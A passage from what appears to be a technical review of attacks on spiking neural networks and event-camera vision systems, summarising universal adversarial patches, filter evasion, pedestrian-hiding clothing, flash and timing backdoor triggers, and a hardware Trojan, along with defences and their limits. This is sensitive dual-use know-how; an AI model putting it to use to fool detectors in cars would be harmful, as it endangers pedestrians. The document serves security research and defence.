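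*Resiliency of SNN on Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2021) tested a different threat on SpiNNaker, the forerunner of SpiNNaker 2, in which the attacker sees only inputs and outputs and changes only a few pixels. The paper concludes that spiking networks "are not inherently robust" against many such attacks, and presents a defence. SpiNNaker runs its neuron models as software, so it probably behaves more like a simulation than Speck does. The title of another paper, *Adversarial vulnerability of neuromorphic processors demonstrated on Loihi chip*, refers to a demonstration on Intel's hardware. Neither that title nor the SpiNNaker paper's abstract gives a success rate, so Speck is the only one of the three chips with a measured loss to discuss.

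### One pattern for every recording

A universal attack uses the same pattern on any input, so the attacker can prepare it in advance. Büchel and colleagues made one patch of events for each of the 11 gesture classes. Their software placed the patch at a random spot in the area where people gestured, adjusted it until the network gave the chosen answer with enough confidence, then moved on to the next training recording. For comparison, they also made random patches where each pixel had a 50 per cent chance of an event at every step.

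The table shows how often a patch produced the chosen answer. The averages cover all 11 classes, including six not listed.

| Chosen answer | Designed patch, simulated | Designed patch, on Speck | Random patch, simulated | Random patch, on Speck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand wave | 99.0% | 89.0% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| Hand clap | 90.3% | 94.0% | 18.8% | 43% |
| Air guitar | 92.3% | 87.3% | 12.6% | 0% |
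| Left hand clockwise | 49.7% | 35.9% | 3.6% | 9.0% |
| Arm roll | 63.6% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 77.0% | 67.7% | 19.1% | 20.1% |

The arm roll patch, which overloaded Speck, accounts for more than half of the average loss on the chip. The network also answered "right-hand wave" for 81 per cent of the random patches, so the 99 per cent result for that gesture is weaker evidence that the patch's design mattered than the results for air guitar and hand clap.

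The attack still depended on where the patch was placed. When Büchel and colleagues moved a patch far from the usual gesture area, it mostly caused a wrong answer other than the one intended, typically the gesture that the network associated with the new location. That would be enough for an attacker who only wants the network to make a mistake.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos also designed a reusable patch. They report that it makes a network misclassify most inputs, and they consider it practical for real-time use.

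### What noise filters stop

Event cameras often come with filters that remove false events, and these might also remove an attacker's events. *DVS-Attacks* (Marchisio, Pira and colleagues, 2021) tested two kinds in software. A background activity filter keeps an event only if a neighbouring pixel reported one shortly before, since real motion usually activates several pixels together. A mask filter counts the events at each pixel and silences every pixel whose count exceeds a limit.

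All five attacks tested edit the events before they reach the filter. The sparse attack uses gradients to choose its changes. The frame attack fills the border of the image with events at every time step. The corner attack starts with two pixels in a corner, then tries other corners and larger areas until the network makes a mistake. The dash attack works similarly but always uses only two pixels. The fifth attack, a moving dash, shifts to new pixels before any pixel has sent enough events to trigger the mask filter.

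The table gives the accuracy on the gesture dataset, which was 92.04 per cent without an attack or a filter.

| Attack | No filter | Background filter | Mask filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 15.15% | Over 90% | High, unless the limit is low |
| Frame | 9.85% | Little improvement | High with a high limit |
| Corner | 0% | 15.15% at best | High with a high limit |
| Dash | 0% | 28.41% at best | High with a high limit |
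| Moving dash | 7.95% at most | 59.09% at best | Below 23.5% with a limit above the attack's own; 71.21% with a lower one |

The background filter works against scattered events but fails against clusters, because it keeps events that have others nearby. The mask filter removes pixels that stay active throughout a recording. An attacker who knows its activity limit can easily evade it, and lowering the limit causes the filter to remove real events. At the setting that gave 71.21 per cent accuracy, the filter reduced accuracy by more than 20 percentage points even without an attack, so nearly all of the remaining loss came from removing real events.

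That trade-off could be worse on a road, where the pixels with the most events may be the ones that show a pedestrian's moving legs. A mask filter would remove their events first. An attacker might also exploit the filter by flickering a lamp over part of the view, which could push those pixels above the limit and make the filter discard all their events. Marchisio and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from how the filter works.

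Attacks that only move events in time pass through a mask filter untouched, because each pixel's event count stays the same.

The frame attack puts an ON and an OFF event at each of the 508 border pixels of a 128-by-128 image, or 1,016 events per time step. SparseFool needed only a few hundred changes for a whole recording. Büchel and colleagues criticise Marchisio and colleagues for not reporting how many events their attacks changed. A simple event counter would probably detect the frame attack, but the dash attack's two pixels could be mistaken for ordinary camera noise.

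### Clothing in front of the camera

An attacker on the street can't edit the event stream but can change what the camera sees. In *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025) designed clothing that makes its wearer hard to detect. They targeted RVT, a detector trained on recordings from event cameras in cars. RVT uses a conventional network, so the result is more relevant to the sensor and the task than to spiking networks.

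The design process was white-box and ran entirely in software. A small network produced a pattern of black and white squares, which suits a sensor that responds to contrast and ignores colour. A graphics program put the pattern on a moving three-dimensional human figure, another program converted the video into simulated events, and the detector processed them. Every stage was differentiable, so the software could calculate how changes to the squares would affect the detector's confidence and adjust the squares to lower it.

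In simulation, the best pattern hid the figure from the detector in 63.1 per cent of sequences, compared with 4.7 per cent for a random pattern. Patterning only the legs hid the figure in 21.9 per cent of sequences, more than patterning only the upper body (4.7 per cent) or only the arms (1.2 per cent). The detector may have relied on the legs because they swing as a person walks and so trigger many events.

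Lin and colleagues then printed the pattern on paper, assembled it into clothes and used a stationary event camera to record people wearing them. They collected 1,400 consecutive images for each outfit. The table gives the share of sequences in which the detector missed the person. The confidence threshold is the minimum score at which the detector reports a person.

| Confidence threshold | Patterned clothes, indoors | Two ordinary outfits, indoors | Patterned clothes, outdoors |
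|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74.3% | 4.3% and 0% | 46.0% |
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 0% and 0% | 21.6% |
| 0.01 | 2.1% | 0% and 0% | 1.4% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% and 0% | 0% |

Lowering the threshold only makes the detector report more doubtful boxes, which doesn't solve the problem. When people wore the pattern indoors, average precision, a score that rises with well-placed boxes and falls with false ones, was 0.0 per cent at all four thresholds. A car that braked for every box at the lowest threshold would probably stop for many things that aren't there.

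The detector also performed poorly before the attack. With ordinary clothes indoors, its average precision at the 0.25 threshold was 14.5 and 18.0 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent in simulation on a figure in plain white. The camera was different from the one used in training. A detector that already performs poorly is easier to fool, so the 74.3 per cent may overstate the effect on a well-adapted system. The outdoor test had no comparison with ordinary clothes, so some of the 46 per cent may be people the detector would have missed anyway.

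Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker outdoor result to moving backgrounds and changing light, but they give no light levels and no distances between the camera and the people. Distance is critical for road safety because the pattern should lose its effect once a person is so far away that a single pixel covers several of the printed squares. Whether that happens at 5 metres or at 50 determines how much time a driver or a braking system would have to react. The camera also stood still, whereas a camera on a moving car would record events from the whole scene.

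### Light in front of the camera

A lamp or laser could reproduce some of the attacks that researchers have so far applied to data, because light can add events. SparseFool mostly adds events, with 28 additions for every removal on N-MNIST, and the attacks on Speck only added them. But a flash that creates ON events also creates OFF events when it ends, which the attacker may not want.

Precise timing also makes the attack harder. Büchel and colleagues designed their patches in steps of half a millisecond, and patches with coarser timing were much less effective on the chip. An attacker would need a light source that changes that quickly and reaches the right pixels, probably a panel of LEDs or a projector rather than a single torch.

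*Can invisible physical events easily fool spiking neural networks?* uses light pulses to attack spiking networks directly. The abstract gives no distance, light level or numerical success rate, so it is hard to say how practical the attack is. The flashlight and laser in *Flashy Backdoor* worked against a network that the attacker had already tampered with during training, which is a much easier target.

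Büchel and colleagues used a real chip with stored recordings, and Lin and colleagues used a real camera with a conventional network, so neither experiment shows how often a physical attack would fool the complete system. Speck's built-in camera would allow a more realistic test. Researchers could train a pedestrian detector for the chip, point the camera at people in patterned clothes or at a flickering LED panel, and record the misses at several distances and light levels, with ordinary clothes and lamps for comparison.

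## Are spiking networks harder to fool than conventional ones?

In several studies on ordinary images, a spiking network kept more of its accuracy under attack than a conventional network of similar design. These results probably overstate the difference, because the attacks relied on approximate gradients for the spiking network. Stronger attacks have since removed much of the advantage. No study seems to have compared matched spiking and conventional networks on event-camera data.

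### Why spikes might resist small changes

Spiking networks may be inherently harder to fool because a neuron's threshold can block small disturbances. In the earlier worked example, the silent neuron ended at a potential of 0.724, against a threshold of 1. If an attacker raised it to 0.9, the neuron still wouldn't spike, and the next layer would receive the same input as before. An active unit in a conventional network would pass the increase on, and later layers could amplify it. The leak also makes old disturbances fade. With a leak factor of 0.9, a disturbance of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.035 after ten steps.

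Coarse, random input coding could also hide small changes. Many early experiments used Poisson coding, in which a pixel's brightness sets its chance of producing a spike at each step. If an attacker brightens a pixel from 0.50 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected number of spikes over 100 steps rises from 50 to 53, but chance alone typically shifts the count by 5. Over 2,500 steps, the expected count rises by 75 and chance typically shifts it by only 25, so longer runs hide small changes less well. The protection is incomplete because an attack alters thousands of values together, and some of the randomness averages out across the image.

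### Comparisons on still images

A preprint of *Is Spiking Secure?* raised this question in February 2019, before most of the evidence existed. In the published version, Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2020) compared a spiking deep belief network, an older design, with a conventional network that had the same number of layers and neurons. They also designed a black-box attack for the comparison. *A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) found that spiking networks tended to resist black-box attacks better than conventional ones, but that their resistance depended heavily on how they were trained.

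*Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues, 2020) gave the fullest early argument that spiking networks are inherently robust. The team compared a conventional network, a spiking network converted from a conventional one, and a converted network trained further with surrogate gradients. All three had similar accuracy on unaltered images.

In the black-box test, a separate conventional network supplied the altered images, and the further-trained spiking network always kept the highest accuracy. The test favoured the spiking network because the images came from the same kind of network as its conventional rival. *Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) found that adversarial examples transfer poorly between spiking and non-spiking networks. The paper also presents an attack that fools both kinds with the same image, so an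 attacker need not rely on images happening to transfer from one kind to the other.

The white-box results were much closer. The further-trained spiking network did 2 to 4.6 percentage points better than the conventional one on CIFAR-10, but worse on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The purely converted networks were no more robust than conventional ones. This fits the Poisson calculation above, because the converted networks ran for 2,500 steps.

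Later networks mostly replaced Poisson coding with direct coding, which feeds the brightness values straight into the first layer and needs far fewer steps. *HIRE-SNN* (2021) reports that ordinary training was not enough to bring out inherent robustness in such networks, and that using fewer steps did not make them significantly more robust.

The claim still has recent support. In *On the Trustworthiness of Spiking Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Systems*, Spyrou, Stratigopoulos and colleagues (2025) trained a conventional convolutional network and an equivalent spiking one on each of three image collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They attacked both networks with PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range on the first two collections and 0.1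 on CIFAR-10.

The spiking networks kept higher accuracy under both attacks on all three datasets, with the widest gap on CIFAR-10. *Uncovering the Representation of Spiking Neural Networks Trained with Surrogate Gradient* (2023) had found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with a different design, although the conventional network was more accurate on unaltered images. Spyrou and colleagues present their results only as charts and do not say which surrogate the attack used or how many steps PGD took, both of which can change the outcome.

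### How a poor gradient hides an attack

Gradient attacks use gradients that software can calculate accurately for a conventional network. For a spiking network, the attack has to use a surrogate gradient, an approximation that is also used in training.

The surrogate's shape involves a compromise. A narrow curve resembles the true step but is almost zero away from the threshold, while a wide one gives usable slopes that may point in the wrong direction. One common surrogate, based on the arctangent, has the slope

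α / (2 · [1 + (π · α · (V − θ) / 2)²])

where α sets how narrow the curve is. For the neuron at 0.724, the slope is about 0.57 with α = 2 and 0.027 with α = 100. The software multiplies such slopes from layer to layer. Leaving the weights aside, five layers of similar neurons would reduce the signal to about 0.06 in the first case and 0.00000001 in the second. In the second case the attack has almost nothing to follow, and it may give up even though a small change to the image would fool the network.

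Researchers call this gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines it as gradients that don't help find adversarial examples, and stresses that those examples still exist. Some defences mask gradients on purpose. *Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking* (Jiang, 2022) describes one that hides the gradients used in training, so that an attacker follows those of "fake" neurons instead.

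Such a defence is fragile because the attacker can choose another surrogate. The surrogate does not affect the output of a finished network, as Lun and colleagues point out. An attacker can therefore try several surrogates when calculating slopes, without changing the network, and keep whichever works best. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) and *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) both test their defences this way. The later paper warns that reusing the training surrogate can give a false sense of security.

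### Stronger attacks on the same networks

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of the surrogate by attacking the same networks with seven or eight different surrogates in turn. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, adjusted the surrogate curve for every neuron, time step and image during the attack. Their method widens the curve where a neuron's potential stays far from the threshold, so that the slope does not vanish. They also changed how the attack sets its step sizes.

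The table gives accuracy on the attacked images, calculated from the reported success rates. In the rows from Xu and colleagues, the weaker attack is the one using the least effective surrogate, and in the other rows it is a standard attack using the training surrogate. Most of the networks had adversarial training, a defence explained below.

| Network | Data | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
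| No defence (Xu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 82.6% | 5.4% |
| HIRE defence (Xu and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | 73.8% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training with generated images (Xu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 65.9% | 44.0% |
| Adversarial training (Wang, Zhao and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 24.6% | 11.6% |
| Same, with a different neuron model (Wang, Zhao and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 1.4% |
| Adversarial training (Wang, Zhao and colleagues) | CIFAR10-DVS | 63.9% | 50.9% |

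The first two rows exaggerate the problem, since a competent attacker would not pick the worst surrogate. For the undefended network, the surrogate its original designers had proposed already cut accuracy to 9.4 per cent. The rows from Wang, Zhao and colleagues better show how misleading ordinary tests are. In the first, accuracy under attack fell by 13 percentage points, far more than the 2 to 4.6 point advantage Sharmin and colleagues found in their white-box tests. Conventional networks need no surrogate, so the error mostly makes spiking networks look better.

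Wang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that researchers have "significantly overestimated" the robustness of current spiking networks. Their work undermines earlier comparisons that used weaker attacks, but they did not test any conventional networks, so it does not show that spiking and conventional networks are equally easy to fool.

Finding adversarial examples for spiking networks may still take more computation. In the supplement to the 2026 conference version, the new attack begins to converge only after about 1,000 steps, which the researchers take as a sign of inherent difficulty. They report that 100 steps on a batch of 256 images took 15.4 seconds on one data-centre GPU, so 1,000 steps would take only about 0.6 seconds per image. This delay could hinder an attack on live input, but not one the attacker prepares in advance.

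### Testing the proposed causes

Wang, Zhao and colleagues also varied the neuron and the input coding, which allows a rough check of the causes Sharmin and colleagues proposed. All the networks below had adversarial training. The figures show the success rate of the best attack on each network, so lower is safer.

| Version of the network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky neurons, direct coding, 4 steps | 88.4% | 93.2% |
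| No leak | 90.5% | 91.2% |
| 8 steps instead of 4 | 79.7% | 89.1% |
| Poisson coding instead of direct | 63.6% | 81.2% |

Removing the leak made the network slightly easier to fool on one dataset and slightly harder on the other, so the leak probably matters little here. Doubling the number of time steps made attacks less successful, the opposite of what Sharmin and colleagues found with Poisson coding.

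Random coding has the best support, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered images by about 7 percentage points on both collections. Its benefit may also be smaller than it looks. Randomness makes the slopes noisy, so the attack averaged them over ten random encodings at each step, and it ran for only 50 steps instead of 100. With more averaging and more steps, the attack might have succeeded more often.

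Sparse gradients are similarly hard to interpret. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) links robustness to how many of a network's gradients are zero. A zero can mean that the output does not respond to small input changes, or that the surrogate gradient has missed the response. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists checks that help tell the two apart. An attack should succeed more often when it is allowed more steps or larger input changes, and should always succeed when the size of the change is unlimited. Attacks that use gradients should also outperform those that do not.

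### An object detector that fails without going quiet

Accuracy alone can also hide a difference in how networks fail. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked four spiking object detectors and their conventional counterparts on still photographs. One spiking detector, EMS-YOLO, kept 71 per cent of its detections, but nearly all of them were wrong, as its mean average precision fell from 0.528 to 0.042. A related conventional detector lost 99.6 per cent of its detections under the same attack. In a car, a monitor that counts detections would flag the conventional detector's failure but could miss the spiking one's.

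The other three spiking detectors mostly lost their detections, as conventional ones do. Only EMS-YOLO met Kang and Baek's criteria for running on a neuromorphic chip, but one detector is not enough evidence to link the failure to those criteria.

A longer, stronger attack removed 89 per cent of EMS-YOLO's detections. Since both attacks aimed to lower the detector's confidence, some detections may have survived the first test only because the attack was unfinished. Kang and Baek argue that misleading gradients were not the cause, partly because the number of lost detections rose steadily with the number of attack steps. Whatever the cause, the first attack, though weak, made the output useless while leaving most of the detections in place.

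### The missing comparison on event data

Most of this evidence comes from still images, not event cameras. With an event camera, both networks receive the same coarse input of ones and zeros, so the spiking network loses any advantage that came from its input coding. Any remaining advantage would have to come from its internal thresholds and leak.

The CIFAR10-DVS result above uses event-camera recordings but includes no conventional network for comparison. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also state a single default limit for their attacks, a change of at most 8/255 to each input value. Such fractional changes may be impossible in a real event stream, even for an attacker who can edit it.

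The timing attacks by Dipu and colleagues come closer to a comparison, since they fooled a conventional recurrent network more often than either of two spiking ones. But the networks differed in structure, and the two spiking networks differed from each other more than the small spiking network did from the conventional one. A matched test would use the same layers and recordings, allow the same number of changed events, and attack each network with the best method available for it. No such published experiment is known, though one may exist.

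### Training defences and their cost

Adversarial training is the main defence for both kinds of network. At each training step, the software alters images to fool the network, then trains it to give the right answer on them. Regularised adversarial training also limits how much each layer can magnify a small change. Both methods depend on the quality of the attack used in training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues say that current methods for spiking networks typically use five to ten PGD steps with the ordinary surrogate, so the networks learn to resist a weak attack. Xu and colleagues adapted one method from conventional networks and found that the resulting spiking networks were less robust than conventional ones in published results.

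A newer defence targets neurons whose potential is close to the firing threshold, because a small disturbance can make them fire or stop them from firing. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates this risk for random disturbances. If these have a typical size of 0.1, a neuron with a potential of 0.95 has about a 31 per cent chance of crossing a threshold of 1, while one at 0.724 has about a 0.3 per cent chance.

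Their method adds a penalty during training for every potential V within a margin δ of the threshold θ:

max(0, δ − |V − θ|)

With a margin of 0.3, the neuron at 0.95 incurs a penalty of 0.25 and the one at 0.724 only 0.024. Training therefore pushes potentials away from the threshold, and the number of neurons near it fell by about 40 per cent. Some neurons have to stay near the threshold to work, so the method also adds random noise to the potential. A small disturbance that raises the potential from 0.98 to 1.01 makes a silent neuron spike if there is no noise, but with noise of typical size 0.2 it raises the chance of a spike only from about 46 to 52 per cent. *HoSNN* (2023) instead uses neurons that adjust their own thresholds to counter disturbances.

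The table shows the accuracy that Wang, Zhang and colleagues report on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 14.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Threshold method | 88.8% | 51.4% | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial | 91.3% | 39.1% | 21.2% | 12.9% |
| Adversarial + threshold method | 88.2% | 63.0% | 42.5% | 20.1% |
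| Regularised adversarial | 91.4% | 42.0% | 23.9% | 14.2% |
| Regularised adversarial + threshold method | 87.3% | 69.2% | 54.6% | 33.1% |

Used alone, the threshold method looks effective against the one-step attack but provides almost no protection against the 40-step attack. The best combination lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 6 percentage points and still misclassifies two-thirds of the attacked ones. Its accuracy under attack fell by 21 points as the attack went from 7 to 40 steps, so a longer attack would probably reduce it further.

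On CIFAR-100, Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tried a stronger, 40-step version of PGD. Adversarial training with the threshold method kept 7.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 7.2 per cent for an earlier method that also makes gradients sparser. Moving potentials away from the threshold also shrinks the surrogate slopes that an attack follows, so part of the measured gain could come from gradient masking. The adaptive surrogate from Wang, Zhao and colleagues would be a good test of this.

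Stronger adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images further. The networks in the table were trained against changes of only 2/255. Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained a different network design against changes of 8/255, and it reached 78.7 per cent on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The most robust network that Xu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, trained with extra generated images, reached only 66.8 per cent, which means it got about one in three images wrong without any attack.

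The effect on the number of spikes is less clear. Wang, Zhang and colleagues say their method adds no computation once the network is in use, but their main results include no spike counts. The penalty can lower a neuron's potential so that it stays silent or raise it so that it fires, so the number of synaptic operations could fall or rise. If the noise stays on in use, the chip also needs a random number for every neuron at every step. Measurements on a chip would show whether a defended network keeps the low energy use that is the main reason to choose a spiking one.

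## Can a network or chip be compromised before it is installed?

Both networks and chips can be compromised before they are installed. In software experiments, attackers who altered a tenth or less of the training recordings made spiking networks give a chosen answer to nearly every input that contained a secret pattern. Accuracy on other inputs hardly changed. Researchers have also built a malicious circuit into a spiking processor on a reprogrammable chip. Evidence for the defences is weaker, because the defences against these backdoors described below ran only in software, and the circuit's designers discussed countermeasures without testing them.

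A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained network, activated by a pattern called the trigger. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry that stays dormant until triggered. An adversarial example, by contrast, needs no advance tampering with the network or chip.

### Who could tamper, and what a buyer can inspect

| Stage | Who could tamper | What a buyer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
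| Training data | Dataset publisher, or anyone who replaces a public copy | Recordings and labels, if the supplier shares them |
| Trained weights | Training service or model publisher | Accuracy on the buyer's own recordings; weights and neuron settings |
| Conversion and mapping tools | Toolmaker, often the chip supplier | Source code, if open; whether the chip's outputs match a simulation |
| Chip design | Designer, supplier of ready-made circuit blocks, or maker of design software | Usually only the finished chip's behaviour |
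| Fabrication | Factory | Circuit layout, by taking a sample chip apart |
| Firmware | Chip supplier, device maker, or anyone who controls updates | Digital signature; code, if supplied |

The easiest defence is a provenance check, which establishes where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Buyers can use a digital signature or a checksum (a short number calculated from the whole file) to detect whether a weight file was altered on its way to them. Even a few changed bits can be enough to compromise a network. Sorrentino and colleagues describe an attack that plants a trigger by altering a small number of stored weights. But a signature offers no protection if the supplier is the attacker, since the supplier will sign the compromised file.

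Converting a conventional network into a spiking one does not remove a backdoor. *Flashy Backdoor* cites work by Jin and colleagues in which more than 99 per cent of backdoors survived conversion. Comparing the chip's output with a simulation's wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because both would run the same compromised weights.

### Triggers in event data

*Sneaky Spikes* (Abad, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024) considers a client who pays an outside company to train a spiking network. The company adds a trigger to some of the training recordings and changes their labels to the answer it wants. The network then learns both the real task and to give that answer when the trigger is present.

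The team cut each recording into 16 frames and tried four kinds of trigger. The static trigger is a square that covers the same pixels in every frame, and the moving trigger is a square that shifts by two pixels per frame. The "smart" trigger goes in the busiest or quietest part of the image. It worked best in the busiest part, using the event sign that was least common there. The dynamic trigger differs for every recording and frame because a second spiking network generates it. This second network trains together with the one under attack, so the attacker must control the training process as well as the data.

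Abad and colleagues poisoned 0.1 to 10 per cent of the training data when testing static and moving triggers. The table gives results for settings they chose for their high accuracy and attack success. Attack success is the share of recordings containing the trigger that the network classified as the attacker intended. N-Caltech101 is an event-camera version of an image collection with 101 object classes.

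| Dataset | Accuracy without the trigger (static attack) | Success, static | Success, moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 67.7% | 100% | 100% |
| IBM DVS Gesture | 92.0% | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| N-Caltech101 | 76.5% | 99.4% | 98.5% |

The attack did not work this well in every setting. On the gesture and CIFAR10-DVS datasets, a static square of 1 per cent of the image size was too small, but 10 per cent was enough. With a 30 per cent square, poisoning 1 per cent of the gesture data gave 99 per cent success. The smart trigger failed on the gesture dataset, probably because there were too few recordings to identify the best position. Some settings reduced ordinary accuracy by several per cent, which a buyer might notice if they had an untampered network to compare.

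The dynamic trigger reached 100 per cent success on N-MNIST and at least 95 per cent in most settings on gestures. When Abad and colleagues asked 25 people to pick the altered image from a set of four, about half found the static trigger and 84 per cent found the smart one. Only 4 per cent found the dynamic trigger at a strength of 0.01, fewer than the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but 96 per cent found it at a strength of 0.1. The strength limits how much each value in a frame may change, and a change of 0.01 may be smaller than the change a single event makes. If so, no pattern of light could produce the trigger, and an attacker would have to alter the frames after preprocessing.

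Two later attacks use properties of the spiking neuron. *BadSNN* (2026) plants a backdoor by varying neuron settings during training. *Event Burst Trigger* (2026) is designed to disrupt object detectors. It uses a compact patch of events with the same sign to build up charge in many neurons at once, so that they release a burst of spikes. A patch made to resemble events from a real object was harder to recognise but did not make the neurons fire together.

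### Triggers in front of a real camera

Because a steady light triggers no events once it is on, *Flashy Backdoor* uses flashes that cover the whole view, with at least one unaltered frame between them. The researchers trained networks on computer-generated flashes, then recorded four people making gestures while a flashlight or laser pointer flashed at the camera.

A network without a backdoor classified 76.4 per cent of 89 ordinary recordings correctly and assigned 9 per cent of 78 recordings containing a flash to the attacker's chosen class. In the most successful attack, the backdoored network assigned 97.9 per cent of the flashed recordings to that class and classified 71.5 per cent of the ordinary ones correctly. The flashes used to train it contained both ON and OFF events, as real flashes usually do. Eight other versions of the attack succeeded between 32 and 90 per cent of the time,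 so an attacker has to predict fairly well how the sensor will record the real flash.

The experiment used a real camera but no neuromorphic chip. Outside the laboratory, an attacker could also have trouble with timing. In software tests on gestures, the attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time with two full-view flashes at the start of a recording, but needed five at the end. If the camera runs continuously, an attacker would not know when the network begins a new recording and might have to keep flashing.

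### Triggers made only of timing

All the triggers described so far add or replace events, so an unusual event count can reveal them. In *T-Backdoor*, Miah, Vu and Bi (2026) used triggers that change only timing. They cut each recording into ten frames, then changed its playback speed, delayed it, or swapped pairs of frames. Swapping frames does not change the total number of events.

With 10 per cent of the training data poisoned, all three triggers succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time on N-MNIST, CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101 at their best settings. On N-MNIST, the backdoored networks were 99.32 to 99.34 per cent accurate on ordinary recordings, against 99.32 per cent for an untampered one, so a buyer's accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. In another test, Miah and colleagues trained one network to link five delays to five different answers, and it gave the intended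 answer more than 99 per cent of the time on all three datasets.

To use these triggers, an attacker needs access to the event stream after installation, for example through the camera's driver. The delay trigger also depends on how the recordings were cut, because it repeats the first frame to fill the gap at the start. In a live stream, the first frame depends on when the software starts each time window. Starting windows at random moments might make the trigger unreliable, though Miah and colleagues did not test this.

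### Searching a network for a backdoor

Defences borrowed from image networks have done poorly. Abad and colleagues adapted four of them:

- ABS stimulates individual neurons and looks for any that push the network strongly towards one answer. It flagged clean networks as compromised, and in poisoned ones it identified the wrong target answer.
- STRIP blends an incoming recording with others and checks whether the network's answer stays suspiciously stable. Results for clean and triggered recordings overlapped too much to separate them reliably.
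- Spectral signatures look for unusual groups in the training data, so that the defender can remove them and retrain. The attacks' success rates changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.
- Fine-pruning removes neurons that may carry the backdoor, then briefly retrains the network on clean data. It often helped, but it could fail against moving triggers.

An attacker who expects fine-pruning can also evade it. The method usually removes neurons from the last convolutional layer, so Abad and colleagues kept that layer fixed while planting a backdoor in the rest of a gesture-recognition network. The attack succeeded 79 per cent of the time before fine-pruning and 89 per cent afterwards.

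*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for a buyer who has a network's weights but no training data. For each possible answer, software searches for an artificial input that raises the average membrane potential of that answer's output neurons as far as possible above the others. A backdoor tends to give the attacker's answer an unusually large lead, so the test flags the network if one answer's lead is a statistical outlier. Checking a gesture-recognition network took 14.5 minutes on one graphics card.

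Potentials were more informative than spike counts because a backdoor can raise a neuron's potential without making it fire more often. The test flagged 88 of 90 backdoored networks. But it also flagged 4 of 30 clean ones, which could make it hard to use where backdoors are rare. A buyer who tested 100 networks, one of them backdoored, would expect one true alarm and about 13 false ones.

Li, Liu and colleagues also tried two methods of evading their own test by training networks with smaller leads. One reduced attack success by about 96 percentage points. The other reduced it by only 29 points but cut ordinary accuracy by 27 points, which a buyer would probably notice.

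The test did much worse when Miah and colleagues repeated it. It caught most attacks on CIFAR10-DVS but only three on N-MNIST and none on N-Caltech101, where Li, Liu and colleagues had caught 28 of 30. It missed older triggers as well as timing ones. Different networks or search settings may explain part of the gap, since Li, Liu and colleagues found that detection on N-MNIST depended on how long the search ran. Even so, a clean result from this test is not enough to approve a network for a safety-critical device.

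Repairing a network has proved even harder than detecting the backdoor. Li, Liu and colleagues limited the strength of signals entering neurons in the early layers, and used the repaired network only when the original gave the suspected answer. In gesture recognition, this kept ordinary accuracy above 92 per cent and reduced the dynamic trigger's success rate to 2.8 per cent, but the moving trigger still worked 38 per cent of the time. Miah and colleagues tested other repair methods on their timing triggers. The attack still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in 47 of 63 combinations of method, trigger and dataset, and only seven gave a meaningful improvement.

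A trusted network would make backdoors easier to detect. *Data Poisoning-based Backdoor Attack Framework against Supervised Learning Rules* (2024) proposes comparing the suspect network's potentials and spikes with those of a known clean network, or using a clean dataset as the reference. But a buyer who already has a clean network for the same task could install it instead of the suspect one.

### A Trojan in one neuron

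*Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis, Kling and colleagues, 2025) considers a chip supplier that also offers cloud training and provides the software that places the network on the chip. During chip design, the supplier hides a small circuit beside one neuron. After training the client's network, it finds a neuron whose failure would do the most damage, and the placement software assigns that neuron to the altered spot.

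The dormant circuit compares the neuron's recent spikes with a stored pattern. In the gesture example, the pattern was ten time steps long, with a spike at every second step. The attacker activates the circuit with a 15-millisecond input designed to make the neuron produce this pattern. From then on, the neuron fires at every step, regardless of the input from the sensor, and its extra spikes spread through the later layers.

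None of the 1,341 gesture recordings activated the circuit by accident. By the rule of three used earlier, the true rate could be as high as about one in 450 recordings, or one activation every 11 minutes of continuous use. The regular pattern probably makes the real rate much lower, but the dataset is too small to show it.

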